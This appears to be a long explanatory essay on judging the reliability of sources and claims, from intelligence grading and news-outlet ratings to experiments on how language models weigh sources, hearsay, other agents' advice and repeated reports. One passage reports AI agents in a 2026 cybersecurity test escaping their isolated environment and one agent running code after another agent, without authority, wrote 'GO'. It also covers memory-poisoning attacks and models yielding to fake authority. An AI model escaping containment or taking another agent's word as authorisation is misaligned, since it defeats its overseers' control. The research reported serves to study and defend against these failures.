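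Samet's main proposal is to replace the two grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on the source, any confirmation and everything else the officer knows. Supervisors could then check officers' judgements, since about 70% of the reports that an officer rates at 70% should turn out to be true. Of his 37 captains, 21 also favoured a single scale. But a single figure doesn't show how the officer arrived at it. If an officer rates a report at 60% and the source later proves to be a fraud, nobody can tell how far to lower the rating. Samet would still keep a record of each source's reliability for managing sources, but this helps only if officers also record in their reports how much they relied on the source.

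Icard would also combine the grades, but would start with the report's credibility and then raise or lower it according to the source's reliability. This order fits how Samet's officers weighed the grades, but that isn't enough to recommend it, because they may have been underrating good sources. Kelly and colleagues' results also suggest that today's analysts may not share the officers' strong preference for the credibility number.

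Icard also proposes a grid that describes messages instead of evaluating them. It crosses three kinds of source (honest, imprecise and dishonest) with three kinds of content (true, indeterminate and false). For example, an honest source with false content has made a mistake, while a dishonest source with false content has told an "objective lie". A dishonest source with true content has told a "subjective lie", as the villager did when he misread the flag and tried to mislead the driver. These distinctions are useful once investigators know what happened, but an officer grading a new report usually doesn't know whether it is true, and so can't tell which cell of the grid it belongs in.

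The most useful form would probably include the source's track record, the evidence from elsewhere, and a probability based on both, but it would take longer to fill in. In the field exercise that Baker and colleagues studied, fewer than half the reports had grades, so even two grades may have been more than busy officers wanted to give.

### Grading whole news outlets

News ratings usually grade the source (the letter) but not the claim (the number). Journalists or fact-checkers assess a website's record and practices, such as whether it corrects errors and says who owns it, and every article on the site gets the same grade. This takes much less work than checking articles one by one. Researchers can also use the ratings to score links shared on social media without reading the articles, and some use them to test AI systems.

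Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. The researchers then estimated the missing ratings and used what the sets had in common to give each of 11,520 sites a single score. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores*, a later collection that partly follows their approach, covers 24,000 sites in more than 100 countries.

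This agreement makes it unlikely that a study's results depend heavily on which set of ratings it used, but it doesn't show that the ratings are right. Goldman's warning about experts applies here, because raters who share the same standards or rely on the same reputations will make the same errors. Lin and colleagues also found agreement on the relative quality of sites, so raters could still disagree about where to set the cutoff for an acceptable one.

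Ordinary readers can produce similar ratings if enough of them take part. Pennycook and Rand (2019), in *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, asked two groups of Americans (1,010 and 970 people) how familiar they were with 60 news sources and how much they trusted them. With Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, the public's average ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

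Excluding people who had never heard of a source made the crowd's ratings much less useful. People tend to distrust names they don't recognise, and most sites that invent stories are obscure, so not having heard of a site is a clue to its quality. In Admiralty Code terms, the crowd treats a source it cannot judge (F) almost like an unreliable one (E). This works well for distinguishing established newspapers from sites that make things up, but it is unfair to good outlets that are new or small.

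If a platform used such ratings to decide what to show people, it would also give them a reason to cheat. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this on 984 Americans by telling half of them that their answers would influence social media rankings. Those participants' ratings were slightly more divided by party, but they distinguished good sources from bad ones just as well. The result is encouraging about ordinary users, but we can infer little from it about organised campaigns, which could coordinate thousands of false ratings.

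Another approach, described by Nieman Lab, is to count a politically diverse audience in a site's favour. Researchers examined this proposal using ratings of 3,765 news sites and the browsing histories of 6,890 Americans. The approach relies on visits rather than opinions, so there are no ratings to fake, but anyone who can fake visits could still interfere.

### Accurate stories that mislead

An outlet's grade is an average over everything it publishes, so readers can't use it to identify a bad article in a good newspaper or an accurate one on a bad site. Nor can they use it to identify an article that leads to a false conclusion even though every statement in it is true.

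In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) measured how much this matters. They ran experiments on how different vaccine stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They combined the results with crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated on Facebook in early 2021, then accounted for how many American users had seen each link.

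Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but they received only 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of all views of vaccine links. The researchers estimated that unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines reduced people's intentions to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total as the flagged stories did. One of the most widely seen was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination. Nearly 55 million people on Facebook saw it, several times the number of views of all the flagged stories combined.

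The story was accurate, and an officer using the Admiralty Code might well have given it an A1. But it couldn't show how many people would have died anyway. Suppose 10 million people get a vaccine that has no effect on their health, and one in a hundred of them would normally die within a year. About 3,800 will die by coincidence in the two weeks after the injection, and each of those deaths could become a true and alarming headline. Readers need this expected number to judge what a single death shows, and it isn't part of either the source grade or the claim grade.

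The figure of 46 is a prediction about people's intentions, not a count of missed vaccinations. It also depends on stories affecting Facebook users roughly as they affected people in the experiments. But the gap is so large that the estimates would have to be very wrong for the flagged stories to have mattered more.

People can also use accurate stories to support a misleading account that the journalist never intended. For example, somebody who wants to show that an election was stolen can share an accurate report about a box of misplaced ballots. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives*, Goel, Green and colleagues (2025) looked for reliable outlets' articles that were especially popular with Twitter users who also shared articles from unreliable sites. These articles were more likely than others from the same kinds of outlet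 to contain themes common in false stories.

This makes the source harder to identify. The newspaper is the source of the report about the ballots, and the person who shares it is the source of the suggestion that the election was stolen. A high rating for the newspaper is no reason to believe the suggestion, but a reader who sees a respected name above the link could easily trust the suggestion more because of it.

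### Labels and looking elsewhere

If people judged outlets badly because they didn't know enough about them, showing them ratings should help. The results of trials have been mixed.

In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality and fail to reduce misperceptions*, Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) encouraged a randomly chosen group of Americans to install a browser extension from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The extension put a coloured label beside links in search results and social media feeds. The study surveyed 3,337 people and tracked the browsing of 968 of them. After three weeks, the researchers found no change on average in how much news people read from poor sources, and the labels didn't make people better at recognising popular false claims about COVID-19 or the Black Lives Matter movement. There were signs of improvement among the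 people who had read the most from unreliable sites. Most participants read little from such sites to begin with, so the labels could not have reduced that amount by much.

Even making the publisher more visible may do very little to help readers judge headlines. Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this on nearly 7,000 Americans in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*. Adding a prominent banner with the publisher's logo didn't make people noticeably better at telling true headlines from false ones, probably because untrustworthy sites tend to publish implausible headlines, so readers seldom learn anything from the logo that they couldn't already guess. Source information is most useful in cases like A5 and E1, where it disagrees with the content, but such cases are uncommon. Even then it can mislead, because people are less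 likely to believe a true headline when they learn that it comes from a site they distrust.

Ratings have looked more useful when researchers measured what people said they would share. In a survey experiment, *Displaying news source trustworthiness ratings reduces sharing intentions for false news posts*, Celadin, Capraro and colleagues (2023) found that people who saw a source rating next to false posts were less willing to share them than people who saw no rating. People scrolling through a real feed, however, can easily ignore a rating.

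Readers can also investigate a source for themselves. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (Wineburg and McGrew, 2019) describes how skilled readers do this, based on observations of 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluating unfamiliar websites. One task compared articles from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for US pediatricians, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. The names are similar, and both websites look professional.

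The students and many of the historians stayed on the page and considered its layout, its references and how official it seemed. Most of the students judged the College more reliable. The fact-checkers left almost at once, opened new tabs to look up what others had written about each organisation, and quickly found out about the split. Wineburg and McGrew call this "lateral reading". It works because a site's owners control everything on its pages, including the description of who runs it, but not what other people say about it.

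Students can learn lateral reading fairly quickly. In *Lateral reading on the open Internet*, Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) compared 271 high-school students who had six 50-minute lessons on it with 228 who had their normal classes. The first group became significantly better at judging online sources. The students weren't assigned at random, so some of the difference could be due to their teachers or schools.

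Leaving an article to check it online doesn't help if the reader searches for the wrong thing. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched the web to check recent false articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned poor-quality sites, which was more likely when they copied the article's headline into the search box. Searching for a false story's headline tends to turn up other sites telling the same story, while searching for the name of the site or organisation is more likely to turn up an outsider's account of who runs it. If the site is too new for anyone to have written about it, the reader is like an intelligence officer with a new source, who has to grade the source F (reliability cannot be judged) and assess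 the report on other evidence.

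## How language models weigh sources and claims

Language models often rely on what somebody else has said to answer a question. Many chat systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches web pages or documents and adds them to the question before the model answers. Models also receive claims from users and, when they work as agents that carry out tasks with software tools, from other agents. All of this is testimony, and a model that relies on it can make many of the same mistakes as a person who does.

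A language model usually has an answer from training, which may conflict with what it reads. Some systems resolve the conflict with a fixed rule, such as always following the retrieved page. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) argues instead for a Bayesian calculation that starts from how often retrieved pages are right in the system's setting. A hospital that checks its own documents could set that rate high, while a system that searches the open web would have to set it lower and examine each source more closely.

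### Reliable sources and accurate claims

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give more weight to reliable sources and accurate claims. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told it that a particular news outlet had given a certain figure and asked the question again. This figure was either the true answer or the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, two or three.

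The researchers used 132 news outlets, chosen to vary in popularity and in reliability according to the expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had combined. They scored each model in two ways. Source discernment is the rank correlation between how far the model's answer moved and how reliable the outlet was. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between how far the answer moved and how much of an improvement the outlet offered, where

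improvement = |first answer − truth| − |outlet's figure − truth|.

If the truth is 40 and the model's first estimate is 50, an outlet that reports 40 offers an improvement of 10, and one that reports 120 offers an improvement of −70. On both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

The experiment covered 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials. These are the results for six of the models.

| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct first answers kept against a wrong figure |
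|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | −0.04 | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | −0.07 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.09 | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |

The other seven were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-5 Mini, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. None of the 13 scored above 0.06 on source discernment. The models' answers followed an outlet's popularity (0.07) about twice as closely as its reliability (0.03), though both effects were small. Newer and larger models were better at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, but not at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that better reasoning helps a model check a claim, but judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not supply.

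The researchers' measure of movement probably makes the source scores look worse than they are. Some questions have answers in the millions and others in single digits, so differences between questions could easily hide the outlet's effect. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing outlets on the same question with the same degree of error. The more reliable outlet moved the answer further in only 51% or 52% of these pairs, counting each tie as half. But if nine pairs in ten were ties and the more reliable outlet won 70% of the rest, the figure would still be only 52%. So the more reliable outlet may usually have moved the answer further in the few pairs where the outlet made a difference.

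A more basic objection is that the models had only the user's word for what each outlet said. When a user says that Reuters gave some figure, the reliability of Reuters matters little if the user's report is itself doubtful. The researchers checked this with 8,000 further trials on GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. In one version they told the model that it had searched the web and verified what the outlet said, and in another they presented the claim as a search result. Neither version changed source discernment significantly. The margins of error were about 0.04, which rules out a large improvement in these two small models.

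### Recognising the better source and relying on it

A model could score badly on source discernment because it doesn't know which outlets are reliable, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the experts' ratings. Changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings but at only 0.09 with the experts'. So the models had both problems, although asking for ratings did raise source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.09.

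Other evidence suggests that models know a fair amount about reputations. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave models screenshots of news articles, changing only the name at the top of the page, and asked whether each showed "a credible, trustworthy news source". The answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images, ranged from over 99% in favour of "yes" for *The New York Times* to about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. Across eight outlets, the model's answers correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings.

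Liao and Cao also found that the outlet's name outweighed the article's evidence by about 1.8 to 1, and called this a failure of reliability. But they asked the models about the source, so a model that relied on the outlet's name was arguably doing what they asked. The experiment is better evidence that models have learned outlets' reputations than that they misuse them.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) supplied each source's record, so that the results wouldn't depend on what models know about real outlets. In each scenario, two observers disagree about a fact, such as where something is, and the model reads how often each observer's past reports were right. The researchers swapped the two records, changing nothing else, and measured how much this changed the model's choice between the two claims. They asked separately which observer had the better record. The table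 also shows how much choices depended on whether the evidence was independent.

| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping records (percentage points) | Effect of independence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0 |

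All six models could say which observer was more reliable, but reliability had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices and completely determined GPT-6 Sol's. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as the correct one, because other clues may count too. Still, if nothing else separated the two reports, a good reasoner would always choose the observer with the better record, even if it was only slightly better. GPT-6 Sol did this, so the older models' poor source discernment may not carry over to newer ones. Its low score for independence doesn't necessarily mean that it ignores independence, because when a model has to choose one claim and the observers' records settle every choice, independence can't change the result.

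Models that neglect a source's record may only need to be told how to weigh the evidence. When the researchers gave two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models an explicit principle for doing so, the effect of swapping records rose by 39 and 47 percentage points.

### Official sources and repetition

Models often have to judge a source without knowing its track record, and the type of source then affects their judgment. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts about invented people, places and products, each from an invented source, so the models couldn't rely on what they had learned in training. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer.

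Overall, the models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. The models also tended to favour newspapers with more readers and users with more followers. All 13 were open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, most of which now have newer versions.

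Repetition could reverse the models' preference for official sources. The researchers gave the models conflicting claims from a government agency and social media users, and presented the users' claim in three ways. The table shows how much each way changed the models' average preference, in percentage points.

| Presentation of the social media version | Change in preference |
|---|---|
| Twice, both times from the same user | 30 |
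| Twice, from two different users | 34 |
| Once, under the names of both users | 6 |

In the first two cases, every model came to prefer the social media version. In the third, the models kept their preference for the government. The models responded strongly to repeated text and only weakly to an additional source, although only the additional source can add evidence. Nadarevic and colleagues found that people also believe repeated claims more, even from sources they know to be poor.

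Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answers when a claim appeared twice as it had originally given when the claim appeared once. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences between sources. It also worked for types of source that the model hadn't seen in training. The researchers haven't shown that the method works on larger models or ordinary documents, where repeated claims are rarely word-for-word copies. A model should still treat a claim as more credible when independent sources agree on it, so it shouldn't be trained to ignore all repetition.

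An official-sounding label with no identifiable source can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked models trivia questions and added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer. The note overturned between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it in seven of eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, with Gemini 3.1 Pro the exception. In most of the models, the note overturned more correct answers than a user who claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer.

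Kumar and Chopra also identified one pattern of internal activity that appeared when a prompt cited a source and another that appeared when it cited a user, and removed them one at a time. In Qwen3.5-27B, removing the "source" pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 70 percentage points and with a wrong user by 17. Removing the "user" pattern reduced agreement with a wrong source by 11 points and with a wrong user by 42. Training a model not to flatter its users may therefore leave it just as ready to defer to a bad source.

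These results are compatible with those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, because a model can defer heavily to anything that looks like a source and still barely distinguish good sources from bad ones.

### When the effect of a name depends on the text

Schuster and colleagues used claims that fitted any source about equally well, but people expect certain groups to make certain political arguments. Loi, who argued for letting AI systems consider sources, tested how models respond when an argument doesn't fit its supposed author. He took two opposing arguments on each of three topics (US policy on AI, Germany's constitutional limit on borrowing, and Swiss nuclear power) and varied the name attached to each. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-6 Sol and an evaluation system called Jev rated the arguments' strength from 0 to 1, producing 2,976 ratings in total.

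The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol, with an anti-war group, CODEPINK, and a conservative student group, the College Republicans.

| Argument | Attributed to CODEPINK | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

The effect of the name on GPT-6 Sol's ratings depended on the text. A preference for the College Republicans alone would have raised both ratings by a similar amount, and a difference in the arguments' quality alone would have produced the same gap under both names. Loi thinks the effect varied probably because an argument for national security seems out of character for CODEPINK, though he didn't isolate this from other differences between the groups. He also had no ratings of the arguments without a name, so the gap could reflect a penalty for CODEPINK, a bonus for the College Republicans, or both.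 For GPT-4o and Jev, the corresponding effects were all below 0.05, which doesn't show that those systems ignore sources.

Models can react in opposite ways to an unexpected author. In Loi's earlier conversations with Claude Sonnet 4, the model's rating of an argument for keeping Germany's borrowing limit fell from 0.65 to 0.60 when he attributed it to Saskia Esken, a Social Democrat, because the argument seemed inconsistent with her party's views. Its rating of an argument for reforming the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 when he attributed it to Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative, because his change of mind suggested that the problem was serious.

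An earlier study by Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, collected 192,000 assessments from four models. Loi points to a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence, which received 85% agreement with no author named and 0% when the researchers attributed it to "a person from China". The model explained that a Chinese person would be expected to agree with the Chinese government. That expectation is no reason to disagree with the statement, though it might be a reason to doubt who wrote it.

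Information about who wrote an answer can change a model's rating of it without changing what the model does next. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) reports that a model rated answers about 0.1 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt said that the model itself had written them. But it corrected all the wrong answers, whoever the supposed author was.

### Hearsay and users who disagree

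A model may also be given a claim from someone it has no information about. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, presented the same information to a model either as "something else you learned" or as something that "someone said", and measured how far the model's stated probability moved in the expected direction. For example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely, so the model's stated probability of rain should fall when it is told about the festival.

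The hearsay version had a smaller effect in 13 of 15 model set-ups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's probabilities, for example, moved by an average of 25.3 points after a plain statement and 19.9 after hearsay, so hearsay from an anonymous "someone" had nearly four-fifths as much influence. It is hard to say whether this is too much, because Jhang had no measure of how far the probabilities should move, and people seldom have a reason to lie about a local festival.

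Hearsay also made GPT-6.1 Sol move in the wrong direction slightly more often, 11.7% of the time rather than 9.2%. Moving in the wrong direction means treating the speaker as anti-reliable, which nothing in the prompt suggested.

Users often argue with a model as well as informing it. A model that never gives in can't learn from its mistakes, while one that always gives in will abandon correct answers. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, therefore tested seven models both when the user was right and when the user was wrong. They summarised how well a model told the two apart with a measure from signal detection theory,

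d′ = z(share of right users it gives in to) − z(share of wrong users it gives in to),

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that gives in to 80% of right users and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 1.7. One that gives in to 95% and 80% accepts more corrections, but its d′ is only about 0.8.

| Models | Gave in to a wrong user | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
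| Ministral 3 (3B, 8B and 14B) | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% to 100% | Too close to the limit to estimate |

Users said the same things whether they were right or wrong, except when citing a book. A model could therefore tell the two apart only by considering the answer itself, so the GPT-6 models' better scores reflect how they judged messages rather than sources. However, Basta and colleagues had to use different questions for right and wrong users. A model may know less about the questions it gets wrong, which could make it more willing to give in on them.

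When users cited a textbook, five of the seven models gave in more readily, and four became worse at telling right users from wrong ones. Users who were right cited real books and users who were wrong cited invented ones, but the models could not look them up. More forceful wording generally had little effect, though it made the GPT-6 models slightly less likely to give in.

Telling models to change an answer only for good reasons mostly made them less likely to change it at all. The share of wrong users who changed Llama's answer by claiming authority fell from 97% to 11%, but the share of correct users who changed its answer also fell, from 99% to 38%.

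Models that give in easily on questions of fact may still hold firm when they have a clear rule to follow. In a second experiment, a model acted as a customer-support agent and was allowed to change a user's email address only after the system confirmed the user's identity. Five of the models, including DeepSeek and Llama, never broke this rule. Ministral 3B broke it in 58 of 672 conversations, usually after the user claimed some authority. The rule specified which source to rely on, whereas the models had to decide this for themselves on the factual questions.

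### Other agents and long-term memory

In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke out of their isolated environment and coordinated through a makeshift message board. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how one agent had decided not to do unauthorised harm to outside systems. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then wrote "GO" on the board, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code.

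Robinson and colleagues tested how agents respond to advice on 24 tasks. The tasks involved finding a safe download among malicious websites, choosing a good second-hand listing over a scam, and choosing a safe repair for faulty code. The agents were GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Without advice, they succeeded about 70% of the time. Advice from a helpful model raised this by about 20 percentage points on average, and advice from a malicious one lowered it by about 41 points.

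When the researchers asked the agents to rate how much the suggested action would help, every model rated helpful advice positively and malicious advice negatively on average. As with the observers' records, the models could make the right judgement when asked but often didn't act on it.

Robinson and colleagues therefore built software that uses these ratings to estimate how useful the adviser is, and compares that estimate with the agent's own ability before following any advice. With this software, agents performed at their usual level even when the advice was malicious, and they kept most of the benefit of good advice. The method is a form of expectation-based updating, so it would probably work less well when an adviser knows something the agent doesn't and recommends a step that looks like a mistake.

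Agents that keep notes between sessions also need to record where their information came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) presents Nous, a memory that stores a probability for each possible fact, such as a person's employer, and updates it with Bayes' rule. On a standard test of long conversations, Nous did no better than keeping the latest statement, because people in ordinary conversation rarely make unreliable statements that contradict what they said earlier. On Singh's own test, which included contradictory and outdated statements, Nous scored 100 when it also had an estimate of each statement's reliability. Keeping the latest statement scored 67, and a language model that read the raw notes scored 90.

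Nous first estimated reliability from wording, rating confident statements above hesitant ones. An attacker can easily exploit this, and one confidently worded falsehood received a reliability of 0.96. This problem illustrates why *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for tests that separate a source's authority from how persuasive its writing is. To fix the problem, Singh scored each statement's origin as well as its wording and used the lower score. If an unknown website had an origin score of 0.2, for example, no statement from it could score higher, however confidently it was worded. When an attacker flooded the memory with false statements, this method stopped every attack, while simpler memories accepted them all.

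The limit works only if the memory records the correct original source. If a trusted assistant summarises a malicious web page and the memory lists the assistant as the source, the page's false claim gets the assistant's high score. To prevent this, a system would have to keep the original source attached to a claim each time another agent passes it on. Singh describes what such tracking would require but hasn't built it.

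## Mistaking repeated reports for independent ones

A hearer who doesn't know where claims came from can also miscount their sources. If three neighbours each say that the local bakery is closing, they may have heard it from three different people or all from the same one. Their words could be identical in both cases, but the hearer should believe them much more if there were three sources.

Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.1, and three sources that are each right 80% of the time assert it. If their reports are independent, the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and belief should rise to about 0.88. If two of them only copy the first, belief should rise only to 0.31, as after a single report. A hearer who mistakes the copies for independent reports will be 88% sure of claims that are true only 31% of the time. With nine copies instead of two, the same mistake makes the hearer more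 than 99.99% sure.

Hearers often don't know whether one source copied another. The table shows what they should believe after three matching reports, assuming that either both later sources copied the first or neither did.

| Chance that the other two copied | Belief after three reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.31 |

Even a slight suspicion that sources copied each other makes their agreement much weaker evidence. When a claim is false, three independent sources will all assert it less than 1% of the time, but a source and its two copiers will all assert it 20% of the time. So when several sources make the same false claim, some of them probably copied it, even if copying is fairly rare.

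*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) describes a 2018 study by Jeffrey Harvey and others of blogs that deny climate change. More than 80% of the blogs relied on a single primary source, a person who claimed to be an expert on polar bears but had never done any relevant research. Someone who read ten of these blogs would find a lot of agreement, but most of it would go back to that one person.

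### When another believer adds nothing

Goldman, whose advice on choosing between experts included looking at how many others agree, warned that the numbers can mislead. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. To see what one follower adds, write the likelihood ratio for the two of them as

ratio for both = ratio for the guru × P(follower agrees | guru believes it, claim true) / P(follower agrees | guru believes it, claim false).

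If the follower is equally likely to agree with the guru whether or not the claim is true, the last fraction is 1, and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. This holds even if the follower adopts only a random 40% of the guru's opinions. For the same reason, a fourth person repeating a rumour doesn't make it more credible if all four simply believed what they heard.

A small group of experts can provide better evidence than a large one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent unless there is evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that this is a poor default because people who work in the same field very often share influences.

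Jennifer Lackey objected in 2013 that people seldom copy blindly. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, discusses her objection using a logic exam in which you can see your classmates' answers. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Lackey points out that Chad may have checked Beth's answer before copying it, or at least considered whether she was good at logic. Either way, his agreement is some evidence that she is right.

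A checker's agreement is stronger evidence the more errors the checker would catch. Suppose Beth is right 80% of the time, and Chad always agrees when she is right and corrects half of her mistakes. His agreement doubles the likelihood ratio from 4 to 8. A prior of 0.1 should then rise to 0.47, compared with 0.31 if he copied blindly and 0.64 if he worked independently.

Barnett accepts that such checking adds support, but argues that some opinions add none. His test is whether you could have predicted the agreement with certainty from the first person's opinion. If Chad might have found a mistake, you couldn't have been certain that he would agree. But if you already know that he considers Beth reliable and copies her for that reason, you learn nothing new from his copying. You would have just as much reason to trust her answer if he had missed the exam.

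The test also applies to people who have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, millions of people judge a chicken's sex from the way it struts, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. If one of them says that a chicken is male, you should be 90% confident that it is. You should be no more confident if they all say so, because they were certain to agree.

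A source's accuracy also does not determine how much information it adds. Suppose Anna, Beth and Chad each work independently and are right 80% of the time, and Dawn adopts whichever answer most of them gave. She will be right about 90% of the time, which makes her the best single person to ask, but her answer adds no information for someone who has already seen the other three.

David Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Coady gives a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. Goldman's arithmetic is hard to dispute when a follower would agree whatever the truth, so the practical question is how often people are like that. Most people probably reject some of the wilder claims they hear, so their agreement is some evidence, though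 much weaker than an independent report.

### Sources that share part of their evidence

Most real sources are only partly independent of each other. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) distinguishes between sharing evidence, conferring before reporting, and having a common background, such as the same training. All of these can make sources agree, but they have different effects on what a hearer should believe.

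Their example of shared evidence is two friends, Alex and Jessie, who both say there will be a storm tomorrow. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend reports a forecast correctly 80% of the time. If you start out 50% sure of a storm, Alex's report should raise your belief to 68%. Jessie's should then raise it to 82% if the friends heard different forecasts, but only to 76% if they heard the same one. In the second case, Jessie's report only makes you more certain of what the forecast was. However many friends repeat that forecast, your belief should never go above 80%, because the forecast is right only 80% of the time.

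A common background has a different effect. Suppose half of all economics schools are good and produce economists who are right 95% of the time, while the others produce economists who are right 65% of the time. An economist from an unknown school is then right 80% of the time. If three economists from different unknown schools make the same prediction, belief in it should rise from a prior of 0.1 to 0.88. If all three went to the same unknown school, it should rise only to 0.75, because a bad school would make all of them less reliable.

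Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, tested whether people allow for this. As in the researchers' earlier study, participants read three experts' predictions of a stock market crash or of growth in Norway's salmon population. They then learned that the experts had all attended the same school. In one experiment with 100 people, belief and trust fell further when the school had a bad reputation than when it had a good one. This isn't strong evidence that people understand dependence, since a bad education is a reason to doubt even a single expert.

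A second experiment, also with 100 people, is more informative. Participants learned whether the experts had attended the same school or different schools, but not how good the schools were. Those told about a single school became less confident in the experts and in both predictions, while the others showed no clear drop in confidence. However, a direct comparison of the two groups was inconclusive for the stock market prediction.

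Dependence can also make a source more useful. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Dependencies in evidential reports*, challenge the traditional view that dependence is simply redundancy. In the exam example, Chad's answer alone is right 90% of the time, because he started from Beth's work and corrected half her mistakes. If you see both answers and they differ, you know that Beth is wrong, because Chad changes only wrong answers. If an independent student as good as Beth had disagreed with her, you would have had no reason to prefer either answer. Pilditch and colleagues found that people tend to prefer independent sources even when dependent ones would tell them more.

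### Whether people notice

Yousif and colleagues tested whether people discount a consensus that comes from a single source. In their first experiment, 240 Americans read invented news articles about the Japanese economy, each citing a named expert. One group read four articles saying that the economy would keep improving, each citing a different expert, and one article saying that it wouldn't. A second group also read four positive articles and one negative one, but the four positive articles all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would continue to improve.

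The researchers repeated this with several changes:

- In Experiment 2, the articles were student essays about a Swedish tax policy, so that readers wouldn't assume the writers had checked the experts' claims.
- In Experiment 3, participants had to identify the cited experts before giving their opinion.
- In Experiment 4, participants first said whether articles would be more believable if they cited different sources or the same one.
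- In Experiment 5, the articles were about whether a bear had appeared on a school campus, and the sources were students at the school.

The table shows how much higher each group's average rating was than that of people who had read one article on each side.

| Experiment | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Japanese economy | 15 | 13 |
| 2. Student essays | 12 | 11 |
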